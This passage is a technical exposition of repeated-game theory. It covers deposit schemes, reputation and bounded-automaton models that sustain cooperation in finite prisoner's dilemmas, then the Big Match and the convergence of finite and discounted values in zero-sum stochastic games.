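| δ | Shortest workable horizon | Horizon sufficient for the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 51 | about 200,000 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3,972 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 353 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2,868 |

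The proof needs such a long horizon because it uses equal deposits and very cautious bounds. At δ = 0.9, it allows for 15 closing rounds that depend on the refund, although only one does, and it sets the refund at about 299, although 1 would be enough. The deposits of 0.85 per round then cost each player nearly 8.5 in present value, out of the 20 that steady cooperation is worth.

Salizzoni and colleagues calculate the shortest horizon for a range of prisoner's dilemmas. They set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and the payoff for lone defection to 1, and vary δ and the payoff r for mutual cooperation. Cooperation is possible in the endless game if r is at least 1 − δ. If r is somewhat above that boundary, two or three rounds are enough, and most of the payoffs they take from well-known studies fall in this region. In Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's version, r is 0.5, and three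 rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.75.

In this prisoner's dilemma, the required δ falls towards 1/3 as the game grows longer, but never below it. The deposits can replace the missing future rounds, but they cannot induce cooperation between players who would be too impatient to cooperate in the infinitely repeated game. In other games, if the players are patient and the game is long, the mechanism can approximate any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their worst one-shot equilibrium does. The full folk theorem covers more payoffs when the minmax payoffs are lower than the one-shot equilibrium payoffs.

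The cheapest scheme collects the deposits as late as possible. In a game of fifty rounds with δ = 0.9, a deposit of 1 in round 49 costs each player about 0.0006, discounted to round 1, while the same deposit in round 1 costs 0.99. But the late deposit works only if the players know when the game will end. A player who learns that play will stop after round 48 can defect in that round with no deposit at stake. Salizzoni and colleagues find that requiring a safety margin between cooperating and defecting moves the deposits to earlier rounds, which they recommend for international agreements that states might leave early.

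The punishment can also be milder. In an eight-player public goods game, Salizzoni and colleagues let some of the other players keep contributing after a defection, and deposits sustain this arrangement too. The refund at stake has to be larger because the defector benefits from those contributions, but the group no longer has to threaten a complete collapse of cooperation.

#### What the intermediary must do

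The intermediary must observe every move and deposit, hold the money, and apply the refund rule it announced before play. It can always pay, because it never owes a player more than that player has deposited. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism shifts the need for commitment from the players to the intermediary. They suggest that a smart contract, a program that releases funds automatically, could serve as the intermediary. The program would still need reliable information about the moves, and the theorem does not cover players or intermediaries who see only noisy signals.

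The theorem assumes that the intermediary has no interests of its own, yet it allows the intermediary to keep forfeited deposits. The players lose nothing under this rule as long as they cooperate, but a real intermediary would have a reason to report defections that never happened.

An intermediary with these powers could enforce cooperation even in a single round if each player deposited 1 before moving. With repetition, the same stake can support fifty rounds of cooperation, because in the first forty-nine the players also have later cooperation to lose. Salizzoni and colleagues conclude that finite games are inefficient because players lack a way to carry incentives across rounds. This is a fair description of the dilemma, but the deposits change the rules of the game just as much as the outside enforcement to which the researchers object.

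### A joint account and a gold watch

Benoît and Krishna had earlier proposed a stake that does not require a third party to judge the players' conduct. In their dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation, a gain of 3. Before a game of T rounds, each player pays 4δ^(T+1) into a joint bank account. The discount factor comes from the bank's interest rate, so each payment grows to 4 by the time the players divide the money. With δ = 0.9 and T = 50, each player pays less than 0.02.

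At the end, both players simultaneously announce how to divide the 8 units. If the announcements match, the bank pays out that division. Otherwise, neither player gets anything. An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is giving everything to one player. The players split the money equally if both have cooperated. If one has defected, the other gets everything, so the defector loses 4, which is more than the 3 gained by defecting.

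Because the account earns interest at the discount rate, an early deposit costs the players nothing. The bank only has to compare two announcements and need not know who defected. However, the defector must agree to a division that gives them nothing. If the other player is certain to claim everything, the defector has no reason to prefer agreeing or refusing, since a mismatch also pays nothing. A defector who could credibly insist on half would probably get it.

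A bonus at the end can have the same effect. Benoît and Krishna give the example of the gold watch that many companies give retiring employees. The watch is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it may be valuable enough to deter misconduct near retirement. In the running dilemma without discounting, a final bonus of 1 for each player is enough, however many rounds are played. The bonus has to match the temptation at the end of a career, which depends on the job. A watch may keep someone from idling on the last day, but it is unlikely to stop a cashier from stealing everything in the till. The employer must also be able to detect misconduct and must not be free to withhold the watch from someone who has earned it.

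The stake can also be emotional. Benoît and Krishna note that a player who would feel bad about betraying a partner after long cooperation has something to lose. In their dilemma, avoiding this feeling must be worth at least 3 units in the last round, however many rounds of cooperation came before it.

### When players retire at different times

In an organization with overlapping generations, as in Benoît and Krishna's folk theorem, younger colleagues can provide the final reward. Suppose each player in the running dilemma stays for twenty rounds, and a newcomer replaces the older player every ten rounds. Both players cooperate in every round except the older player's last, when only the older player defects. If anyone deviates from this pattern, all present and future players defect forever.

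Without discounting, a player who defects one round before retirement gains 1 but loses the final payoff of 3. In the older player's last round, the younger player could avoid a payoff of −1 by defecting, but would forfeit ten rounds as the older player, worth 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. A full career yields 38 units, an average of 1.9 per round. With discounting, the pattern requires δ to be at least about 0.58, compared with 1/3 for two permanent players. The temptation to defect is strongest one round before the older player retires, when the younger player can gain 1 by defecting and also avoid the −1 due in the next round.

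Newcomers must know what happened before they arrived, because if the younger player defects in the older player's last round, the victim has left and cannot retaliate, so a newcomer has to carry out the punishment. The organization must also have no known last round, or cooperation would unravel through all the generations. The model therefore still relies on an infinite horizon for the organization, even though each player's career is finite.

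In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) uses overlapping careers to explain why people cooperate more in lasting organizations than a static model predicts. He shows that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks because they have many years left to enjoy the rewards, like the younger player who accepts −1 in the example.

*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves a folk theorem for such organizations when lives and overlaps are long enough. The theorem does not require the one-shot game to have several equilibria or the set of payoffs to have full dimension. The dimension condition is unnecessary because the group can wait until an offender has retired before rewarding the players who punished them.

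The players may be able to do better than any average of the stage-game payoffs. Current rounds count for more in a young player's lifetime payoff, discounted to birth, than in an old player's, so generations can gain by trading payoffs. Suppose overlaps last twenty rounds, δ is 0.9, and the players randomize jointly so that the young expect 8/3 per round and the old expect 0. Everyone's average discounted payoff over a career is then about 2.4, more than the 2 from constant cooperation. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, show that the possible payoffs depend on δ and the length K of an overlap only through δ^K. The gains from trade therefore increase as K grows with δ fixed, but disappear as δ approaches 1 with K fixed. Old players may refuse to accept their low payoffs, even though the trade is feasible. However, Kim and Morooka report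 that a folk theorem by Morooka, which fixes δ before the length of the overlap, obtains equilibrium payoffs from the larger set.

### Doubt about the other player

A threat can also come from uncertainty about the opponent. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies an undiscounted game in which Column thinks there is a small probability p that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary player with the usual payoffs. The solution concept is sequential equilibrium, in which every move must be optimal given the player's beliefs, and players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

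If it becomes common knowledge that Row is an ordinary player, both players defect from then on by backward induction. An ordinary Row who defects after Column has cooperated reveals that Row is ordinary. Row can gain in that round, but gets 0 in every later round.

Row could instead imitate tit-for-tat. If Column cooperated in the previous round and n rounds are left, Column can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 2pn − 1 in the running dilemma by responding with the trigger strategy. A player who follows tit-for-tat never falls more than 4 units behind the opponent, so Row can expect nearly as much by imitating it. When enough rounds remain, this payoff exceeds the single gain from defecting, so Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty. Column then learns nothing from Row's behaviour, and p stays the same.

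With the running payoffs, Row imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain (502 if p is 1%). Column may still defect occasionally, but each defection leaves Column worse off, and Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the game. If one excludes equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, neither player defects before roughly the last 503 rounds, which are about 0.5% of a 100,000-round game.

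These bounds are far from tight, as Kreps and colleagues show with a case in which Column is certain to face tit-for-tat. Their formula allows for defections in the last ten rounds, although there should be one only in the final round. Cooperation can also last much longer under another kind of doubt. If each player has an independent 1% chance of being bound to the trigger strategy, the calculation for Salmi's informed players applies again, and there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with certainty until about nine rounds before the end.

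The players can cooperate even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, provided Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column acts deceived because doing so gives a higher payoff. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of knowledge. Cooperation can survive as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is an ordinary player, just as it can when the last round is not common knowledge.

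Whether cooperation survives depends on the kind of doubt. In a second model, each player thinks the other may have payoffs that favor mutual cooperation over defecting alone. In one equilibrium, the players then cooperate until the last few rounds, but in others they do not. The doubt must also be mutual. If everyone knows that Row has the usual payoffs, Row is certain to defect in the last round. Column then defects in that round too, even if Column prefers mutual cooperation, and cooperation unravels.

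#### Almost any outcome has a suitable type

Fudenberg and Maskin show how much depends on the type of player the modeller adds. The modeller can choose any plan that gives each player more than a one-shot equilibrium does, and add a small chance that a player is "crazy". A crazy player follows the plan until someone departs from it, then plays the one-shot equilibrium. Ordinary players will follow the plan too if enough rounds remain. In the running dilemma with a 1% chance of such a type, they cooperate whenever at least 200 rounds remain. A player gains at most 3 by defecting, whereas cooperating loses at most 1 if the opponent is ordinary and defects, and gives a 1% chance of earning 2 in each of 200 or more rounds.

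For two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin extend this to all payoffs above the minmax level by dividing the game into three phases. In the first and longest, the players use the strategies of the infinitely repeated game and punish any departure for a set number of rounds. In the second, they finish any remaining punishment but ignore new departures. In the third, crazy players punish opponents who departed in the second phase. The last two phases have fixed lengths, so they barely affect the average payoff of a long game. The proof also depends on players' beliefs after an unexpected move. Fudenberg and Maskin note that the theorem fails if a player who sees a departure becomes certain that the opponent is ordinary.

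A modeller can obtain practically every outcome of the infinitely repeated game in a long finite one by choosing different crazy types, each with an arbitrarily small probability. This undermines the hope that reputation would narrow down the equilibria of repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one could still judge an outcome by the plausibility of the type it requires. Cooperation based on a tit-for-tat type would then be more credible than an outcome that needs a very peculiar type.

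Benoît and Krishna reply that a single type can support all these outcomes. Their irrational player is indifferent to every payoff, so they will reward or punish anyone. Suppose each player in the running dilemma has a 1% chance of being this type. In the closing rounds, ordinary players always defect, while indifferent players cooperate if nobody broke the plan earlier and defect otherwise. An ordinary player who has kept to the plan then expects 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 from each closing round. Over 34 closing rounds this comes to 1.02, enough to deter a defection that gains 1. With more closing rounds, the same type can support very unequal outcomes. Because the irrationality has to appear only near the end, Benoît and Krishna suggest calling it "senility".

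Their reply shows that we cannot predict the outcome from the type alone. But the indifferent player only makes these outcomes possible, while Kreps and colleagues' tit-for-tat type limits the number of defections in every sequential equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues' model therefore makes a prediction if there is independent evidence that players believe such a type is possible. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

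## A prisoner's dilemma between players who cannot count the rounds

Players who can carry out only fairly simple strategies can cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma even without stakes, tolerance for small losses, or doubts about each other. Such a player is usually modeled as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, called its size. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move.

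| Strategy in a game of T rounds | States required |
| --- | --- |
| Always defect | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 |
| Trigger strategy | 2 |
| Trigger strategy through round T − 1, then defect | T |

To see why the last strategy needs T states, suppose that Column uses the trigger strategy in the running dilemma, without discounting. Column makes the same move every round until Row defects, so until then the current state of Row's machine determines its next state. A machine with fewer than T states must repeat a state by round T, and from then on it cycles through the same states. Its state in round T is therefore one it has already been in, so if it defects in round T, it must also have defected earlier.

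Row's first defection can therefore come no later than round T − 1. Defecting in that round gains Row 1 but loses it 2 in the last round, so a pair of trigger strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Sorin gives the same result for tit-for-tat when both machines have at least two states but fewer than T.

The finite game now resembles the endless one because the machine cannot treat the last round differently from all earlier rounds. Any move it makes in round T is one it has also made in an earlier round. The players may know T and optimize exactly, but they must choose their machines before round 1. A player who could switch machines just before round T would defect.

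This simple result applies only to players with very little memory. Counting to 100 takes 100 states, which seven bits of memory can provide, and almost all firms and governments have at least that much.

### Machines much larger than the game is long

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that the machines can be far larger. Neyman restates the theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* as follows. For every positive integer k there is a length T₀ such that, in any game of T ≥ T₀ rounds, if the maximum sizes of both machines lie between

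T^(1/k) and T^k

states, some equilibrium in mixed strategies has an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses a machine at random.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, illustrate the theorem with machines of a million states in a game of 100 rounds. Here k = 3, so the machines may have from 5 to 1,000,000 states, and the payoff in the running dilemma is at least about 1.67 per round. However, the theorem establishes only that a sufficient number of rounds exists for each k, and 100 may be too few.

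If the machines are large enough, the game becomes the ordinary finite game. A machine with 2^T − 1 states has one for every sequence of moves the opponent could have made before any of the T rounds, so it can carry out any strategy. That is 1,048,575 states for 20 rounds and about 10³⁰ for 100, and players with machines this large defect in every round. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the theorem to other two-player games and to the full range of folk-theorem payoffs. Only one of the two machines needs a number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that both have at least as many states as there are rounds.

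### How an equilibrium keeps a large machine busy

A machine with a million states could easily count to 100, so the equilibrium has to use up those states on something else. Sorin sketches a way to do this, which relies on the number of possible histories growing exponentially with their length. Even a short exchange of moves can have a great many versions. The strategies prescribe a different response to each version and punish a wrong response with permanent defection, which leaves no states free for counting.

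A simplified version has 10,000 rounds. In the first twelve, Row sends a message by cooperating six times and defecting six times in a random order, while Column defects. There are 924 such messages, and Row's total payoff is the same for each. The players then cooperate, except that in twelve rounds of every thousand they must both play the moves of the message again. If either makes a wrong move, both defect from then on. Column's machine must track the message and its position in the thousand-round cycle, which takes roughly 924,000 states. A message from Column takes up states in Row's machine in the same way.

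Suppose Column's machine has no spare states. To defect only in the last round after one particular message, it would need about 10,000 states for that message instead of 1,000, so it would have to give up nine others. Column would gain 1 if the chosen message arrived, but would be nine times as likely to receive a message the machine could no longer repeat, and would then lose more than 17,000. Counting therefore lowers Column's expected payoff. If the players follow the plan, they average about 1.97 per round. For larger machines, slightly longer messages are enough to make counting unprofitable, because the number of messages grows exponentially with their length.

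The messages have to be random, because a player who knew the message in advance could drop all the others and use the freed states to count the rounds. They also have to fit the size of the machines. With 9,000 spare states, about 1% more than the plan requires, Column could count to the end after one of the messages, though the expected gain would be only about 0.001 units.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes this kind of cooperation because it depends on using up the machine's capacity with a complicated pattern and collapses when there is noise. In the example, one mistaken move while repeating a message ends cooperation permanently. Neyman's theorem is better evidence that limiting complexity can remove the logical obstacle to cooperation than that real players cooperate for this reason. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium.

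Reducing a player's payoff for each state in their machine has a different effect from limiting the number of states. If each state lowers the payoff by 0.02 in a game of 100 rounds, counting to the end would gain 1 but require 98 more states than the trigger strategy, which would lower the payoff by 1.96. However, two players who follow the trigger strategy never use the state in which they defect. Each could gain 0.02 by removing it and always cooperating, so the trigger strategies are not an equilibrium. If one player did this, the other would do best to defect throughout. Sorin describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein in which players of the endless game prefer smaller machines. In equilibrium, both machines have the same number of states, use each state only once per cycle and change their moves at the same time.

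### Players who remember only recent rounds

A player with bounded recall bases each move only on the last k rounds. If both players keep cooperating, such a player remembers the same k rounds of mutual cooperation at every round from k + 1 onwards, so it must recall at least T − 1 rounds to cooperate until round T and then defect. A player who recalls ten rounds of both players' moves can distinguish about a million recent histories, but cannot tell round 11 from round 100 if both players have always cooperated.

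Bounded recall also limits punishment when a player remembers only the opponent's moves, because the player forgets a defection once the opponent has cooperated for long enough. A player who remembers both players' moves can punish for ever with a recall of one round, by cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round.

Aumann and Sorin use this forgetfulness to find conditions under which every equilibrium without randomization is close to the best outcome. They study games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of these games, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In their simplest example, both players get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Repetition alone does not rule out an equilibrium in which they get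 1 in every round.

Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that remembers only a fixed number of the opponent's latest moves. The possible automata must include every one that always makes the same move. Aumann and Sorin prove that equilibria without randomization then exist, and that all of them give both players nearly 2 when the game is long and the chance is small. A player getting only 1 could imitate an automaton that always chooses the first action. The opponent would experiment to find out which automaton it was facing, and would end up choosing the first action too.

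The opponent can risk experimenting because no automaton with this kind of bounded recall punishes forever. Limiting the number of states would not be enough to rule out permanent punishment, since the trigger strategy can punish forever with only two states.

The theorem covers both finite and infinite games. Aumann and Sorin define a game's effective length as T if it has T undiscounted rounds and as 1/(1 − δ) if it is infinite and discounted. The last round causes no unravelling because the best outcome is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The difficulty is reaching the better of two equilibria, and knowing when the game ends does not make that harder.

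Aumann and Sorin report an earlier calculation by Aumann, Mordecai Kurz and Jonathan Cave for the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. If players remember only the opponent's last move, each has eight strategies. When the three repeatedly removed strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, only tit-for-tat remained.

### An end that players do not perceive

Players who can count the rounds may still give no thought to the last one. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that a good model should describe a situation as its participants perceive it, including the factors they consider relevant. On this view, the true number of rounds does not determine whether a finite or an infinite-horizon model is appropriate. An infinite-horizon model fits two players in a twenty-round game who always reason as though another round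 will follow, but not partners in a thirty-year contract who are already planning for its expiry.

This partly answers Benoît and Krishna's objection that rational players would not see twenty rounds as endless. Such players can count to twenty, but Rubinstein's claim is about what people take into account, and people often ignore things they could easily work out.

Their other objection, about defection near the end, is harder to answer. Rubinstein sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use in social reasoning, not an attempt to predict behaviour, so a failed prediction does not by itself count against his position. But players who change their behaviour because the end is near evidently consider it relevant, so by Rubinstein's own standard the infinite-horizon model does not fit the rounds near the end.

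On Rubinstein's view, the choice of model depends on how the players reason, so the same relationship may call for an endless model at first and a finite one later. Benoît and Krishna would keep the known length and specify what sustains cooperation as the end approaches, such as a stake or a tolerance for small losses. This requires more assumptions but can also help predict when cooperation will stop. For example, Radner's players who accept a loss of 0.01 per remaining round can cooperate until 99 rounds before the end. The endless model may be good enough for asking whether two firms can sustain a cartel while they give little thought to its end.

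#### Horizons that are too large to tell apart

Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, change the number system to represent a game whose end is too distant to perceive. They use alternative set theory, which has "huge" natural numbers that exceed every finite one. Two quantities are indiscernible if both exceed every finite number, or if they are bounded and differ by less than 1/i for every finite i. Sakahara and Sato give the example of a heap of a billion dollar bills, which looks the same to anyone after one more bill is added.

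Suppose this prisoner's dilemma lasts a huge number of rounds T and the players compare average payoffs. If both start defecting one round earlier, each player's average falls by 2/T, which is indiscernible from zero. But T such steps reduce the average from 2 to 0. Backward induction moves through a chain of such steps, and Sakahara and Sato note that it may fail unless one assumes that preferences between neighbouring outcomes also hold between the two ends of a huge chain.

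Their chain store game, from Reinhard Selten, shows how discounting matters. A chain has branches in T cities. In each city in turn, a local store decides whether to expand, and the chain either accommodates or fights any expansion. For example, payoffs that fit their ranking of the outcomes would give the chain 5 if the local store does not expand, 2 if the chain accommodates and 0 if it fights, and give the local store 1, 2 and 0 in the same cases. In an ordinary finite game, the chain accommodates in the last city and, by backward induction, in every earlier one, so all the local stores expand.

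If T is huge and the chain looks at its average payoff, fighting one local store lowers that average by 2/T, which is too small to notice. It is then an equilibrium for the chain to fight every expansion and for no local store to expand, even if accommodating one store would not encourage the others to expand.

With a fixed discount factor, fighting in any finite round has a discernible cost, so the chain must have something to gain from it. Suppose that the local stores do not expand until the chain first accommodates one of them, and that all later stores then expand. Fighting costs the chain 2 now and preserves 3 in every later round, so it is worthwhile if

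3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, δ ≥ 0.4.

This is the same threshold as in the endless game. If δ is lower, the chain accommodates and the local stores expand in every finite round. Fighting in the last round lowers the chain's payoff, discounted to the start, by 2δ^(T−1), which is indiscernible from zero, so the threat does not unravel.

The number system makes Rubinstein's position precise, but it does not determine which real horizons people perceive as huge. It also shares the weakness that Mailath and colleagues found in Radner's measure. Sakahara and Sato have players judge every later decision by their preferences over the whole game, so the chain treats the loss in the last city as negligible, even though a manager who had reached that city would see a loss of 2 and no later profits to protect.

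## The Big Match: the value carries over but the strategy does not

A known last round changes the payoffs that players can get in a prisoner's dilemma, but in many games of pure conflict it hardly changes the payoffs and can still change the strategies needed to get them. The usual model of such conflict is the zero-sum stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game has several states, and in each one the players' moves determine the round's payoff and the probability of each state in the next round. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. As before, the value is the amount that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. All payoffs below are either averages over T rounds or discounted averages.

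The best-known example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette published in 1957. In each round, player 1 decides whether to stop the game and, at the same time, player 2 chooses L or R. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stops | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Player 1 continues | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

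Player 1 wants to stop in a round when player 2 plays L, but by stopping against R, player 1 forfeits the rest of the game.

### One value and two stopping rules

Player 2 can toss a fair coin in every round. Player 1 then expects 1/2 per round whether the game has stopped or not, so the value is at most 1/2 for every game length and discount factor.

To show that player 1 can guarantee 1/2 in the discounted game, write λ = 1 − δ for the weight of the present round. Suppose that the game is worth 1/2 whenever it continues, and that player 1 stops with probability x. Player 1 then expects

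- x + (1 − x)(1 − λ)/2 if player 2 plays L,
- (1 − x)(1 + λ)/2 if player 2 plays R.

Both equal 1/2 when x = λ/(1 + λ), so player 1 guarantees 1/2 by stopping with this probability in every round.

In the finite game, Player 1's optimal stopping probability depends on the number of rounds left. Suppose m rounds remain and a game with m − 1 rounds left is worth (m − 1)/2 in total. Stopping yields a total of m against L and nothing against R. If Player 1 stops with probability x, the expected total is therefore xm + (1 − x)(m − 1)/2 against L and (1 − x)(m + 1)/2 against R. Both equal m/2 when x = 1/(m + 1). By backward induction from the last round, the value is an average of 1/2 per round for a game of any finite length.

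Both versions have the same value, but their stopping rules differ. At λ = 1/100, player 1 stops with probability 1/101 in every round of the discounted game. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, player 1 also starts at 1/101, but the probability rises to 1/11 with ten rounds left and 1/2 in the last round. This is equivalent to choosing at random, before the game begins, among 101 equally likely plans: stop in round 1, stop in round 2, and so on up to round 100, or never stop.

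### The discounted strategy in a game of 100 rounds

Suppose player 1 uses the discounted rule in the 100-round game, and player 2 always plays L. Player 1 gets nothing until the game stops and 1 per round afterwards. The chance that the game has stopped by round t is 1 − (100/101)^t, and the average of these chances over the 100 rounds is

(100/101)^100 ≈ 0.37.

Player 2 can do no better than this against the rule, so the rule guarantees player 1 0.37, which is less than the value of 0.5. The shortfall remains in longer games between more patient players. If λ is 1/T in a game of T rounds, the rule guarantees (T/(T + 1))^T, which falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as T grows.

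The rule fails because it ignores how many rounds remain. In the discounted game, rounds after the 100th carry about 37% of the weight, and a player who has not yet stopped can still earn much of it. The finite game has no later rounds, and against L, player 1 has a 37% chance of reaching the end without stopping. The best constant stopping probability for 100 rounds, about 1.4%, does slightly better but still guarantees only about 0.41.

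The finite rule also does badly when player 1 is wrong about the length. If player 1 prepares for 100 rounds and the game ends after 50, player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff to about 0.25 by playing L throughout. If the game lasts 200 rounds, player 2 can do the same by playing R for 100 rounds and L afterwards, provided that player 1 always continues after round 100 if they haven't stopped by then.

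### A discounted average is a mixture of finite averages

The discounted average can be written as a weighted average of the finite ones. Let Aₙ be the average payoff over the first n rounds. Then

discounted average = Σ (1 − δ)²nδ^(n−1) Aₙ, summed over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

To check this, take the payoff of round t. It appears in every Aₙ with n ≥ t, with weight 1/n. Its total weight is therefore the sum of (1 − δ)²δ^(n−1) over all n ≥ t, which is (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), as it should be. (A game that stops at random lasts n rounds with probability (1 − δ)δ^(n−1). The extra factor n arises because a longer game contributes a larger total.)

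At δ = 0.99, lengths of up to 100 rounds have about 27% of the weight, and the mean length is 199. A strategy that guarantees 1/2 in the discounted game also guarantees 1/2 on average over this mixture of lengths, but it may do badly at a particular length. The table shows this for the rule of stopping with probability 1/101.

| Rounds | Average if player 2 always plays L | Average if player 2 always plays R | Lowest average player 2 can enforce |
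| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weighted over all lengths, the averages against L and against R are both exactly 1/2. Against L, the low averages in games of up to 158 rounds offset the high ones in longer games. But a player 2 who knows the length can avoid the high averages by choosing the reply that is worst for player 1 at that length.

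The identity is more useful for going from finitely repeated games to discounted ones. If one strategy guarantees nearly the value at every sufficiently large n, it also guarantees nearly the value at every δ close to 1, because the mixture then gives short games very little weight. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (Ziliotto, 2014) uses the same argument for any weights that never increase from one round to the next. If round n has weight wₙ, the average over the first n rounds has weight n(wₙ − wₙ₊₁) in the mixture.

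### When the two values have the same limit

In the Big Match, the finite and discounted values are equal at every length and every δ. In most stochastic games they differ, but Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that they approach the same limit in every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and moves.

The finite and discounted values can converge slowly to their common limit. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example in which two players each decide when to switch to a second move. The payoff is 0 until somebody switches. If one player switches alone, player 1 gets 1 for ever, and if both switch in the same round, player 1 gets 0 for ever. The discounted value is 1/(1 + √λ), which tends to 1 as λ tends to 0 but is only 0.909 at λ = 0.01. Renault's recursion for the finite values gives about 0.907 at 100 rounds. These two values are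 much closer to each other than to the limit of 1.

Ziliotto (2018), in *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games*, proves a general result that also covers games with infinitely many states or moves. (Tauberian theorems relate equal-weight averages to discounted ones.) The finite values converge uniformly over all starting states if and only if the discounted values do, and the two limits are then the same. The theorem requires every finite and discounted game to have a value, and these values to satisfy Shapley's equations, which set today's value equal to the value of a single round in which each outcome gives the present payoff plus the suitably weighted value of the next state.

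The proof compares a long game of n rounds with a discounted game in which λ = 1/n. Suppose that the finite values have nearly settled. Over the first small fraction ε of the rounds, the two sets of weights differ by an amount of order ε². After that, both games continue from the same states, with about 1 − ε of the total weight still to come. If g is the largest gap between the two values, then

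g ≤ (1 − ε)g + Cε²

for some constant C, so g is at most Cε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the gap disappears. A longer argument proves the converse.

#### Values that never settle

By the theorem, either both families of values converge or neither does, and in some games neither does. Ziliotto's *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013) describes such a game, with finitely many states, in which the players see each other's moves but learn about the state only through a public signal. The game's discounted values do not converge as λ goes to 0. This example disproved a long-standing conjecture that the values of long zero-sum repeated games always converge, and a second conjecture about what a better-informed player can guarantee.

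As Ziliotto later explained, each player's strategy in the discounted game amounts to choosing a whole number. Player 1 may choose any multiple of some fixed number r, but player 2 may choose only every other multiple. Both want to be as close as possible to a target that rises by 1 each time λ is divided by 4. Player 1 has an advantage when the nearest multiple is one that only player 1 may choose, and otherwise neither player has one. As λ shrinks, the value therefore keeps moving between 1/2 and some higher number.

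Ziliotto builds on this game to show why the convergence must be uniform. Player 2 first chooses between two versions of the game, one allowing player 2 the even multiples and the other the odd ones. Player 1 may then wait, at a payoff of 1/2 per round, before starting. With discounting, waiting does not help player 1, because the future looks the same in every round. Player 2 can therefore pick the version that suits λ and hold the value close to 1/2. In a finite game, the target changes as the end approaches, so player 1 can wait until the number of remaining rounds is unfavourable to player 2, whichever version player 2 picked. The finite values therefore stay above 1/2 by a fixed amount, although the gap guaranteed by the proof is less than 0.001.

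In the last step, player 2 gets the option of conceding a fixed payoff slightly above 1/2 in every round instead of playing. Player 2 takes it in long finite games but not in discounted ones with small λ. From this starting state, the finite and discounted values both converge, but to different limits. The theorem still holds, because the values from some of the other states do not converge. Two values that both converge from the starting state therefore need not have the same limit.

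### One strategy for every long game

Even when the values agree, player 1 may not know T or δ. Game theorists therefore look for a uniformly good strategy, one that is nearly optimal for every long enough horizon and every high enough discount factor. If, for every ε > 0, both players have strategies that secure the same number to within ε at all such horizons and discount factors, that number is the game's uniform value.

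Player 2's coin tosses are uniformly good in the Big Match, but no rule that depends only on the round number can guarantee player 1 more than zero in this sense. Under any such rule, there is a round N after which player 1 has less than a 1% chance of stopping. Suppose player 2 plays R through round N and L from then on. If player 1 stops by round N, every later payoff is 0. Player 1 therefore gets at most N in total through round N and has less than a 1% chance of getting anything afterwards. In a long enough game, the average is at most slightly above 0.01, and the same argument works for any smaller percentage.

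David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a solution in 1968 that makes player 1's choice depend on player 2's past moves. In the version that Renault presents, player 1 fixes a whole number M in advance and keeps track of d, the number of times player 2 has played R minus the number of times player 2 has played L. Player 1 then stops with probability

1/(d + M + 1)².

With M = 9, player 1 stops with probability 1% in round 1. If player 2 keeps playing L, player 1 earns 0 per round while becoming more likely to stop, and is certain to stop by round 10. If player 2 keeps playing R, player 1 earns 1 per round and becomes less likely to stop, so the chance of ever stopping is only 10%.

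Renault proves that over any T rounds, and against any strategy of player 2, this rule gives an average of at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

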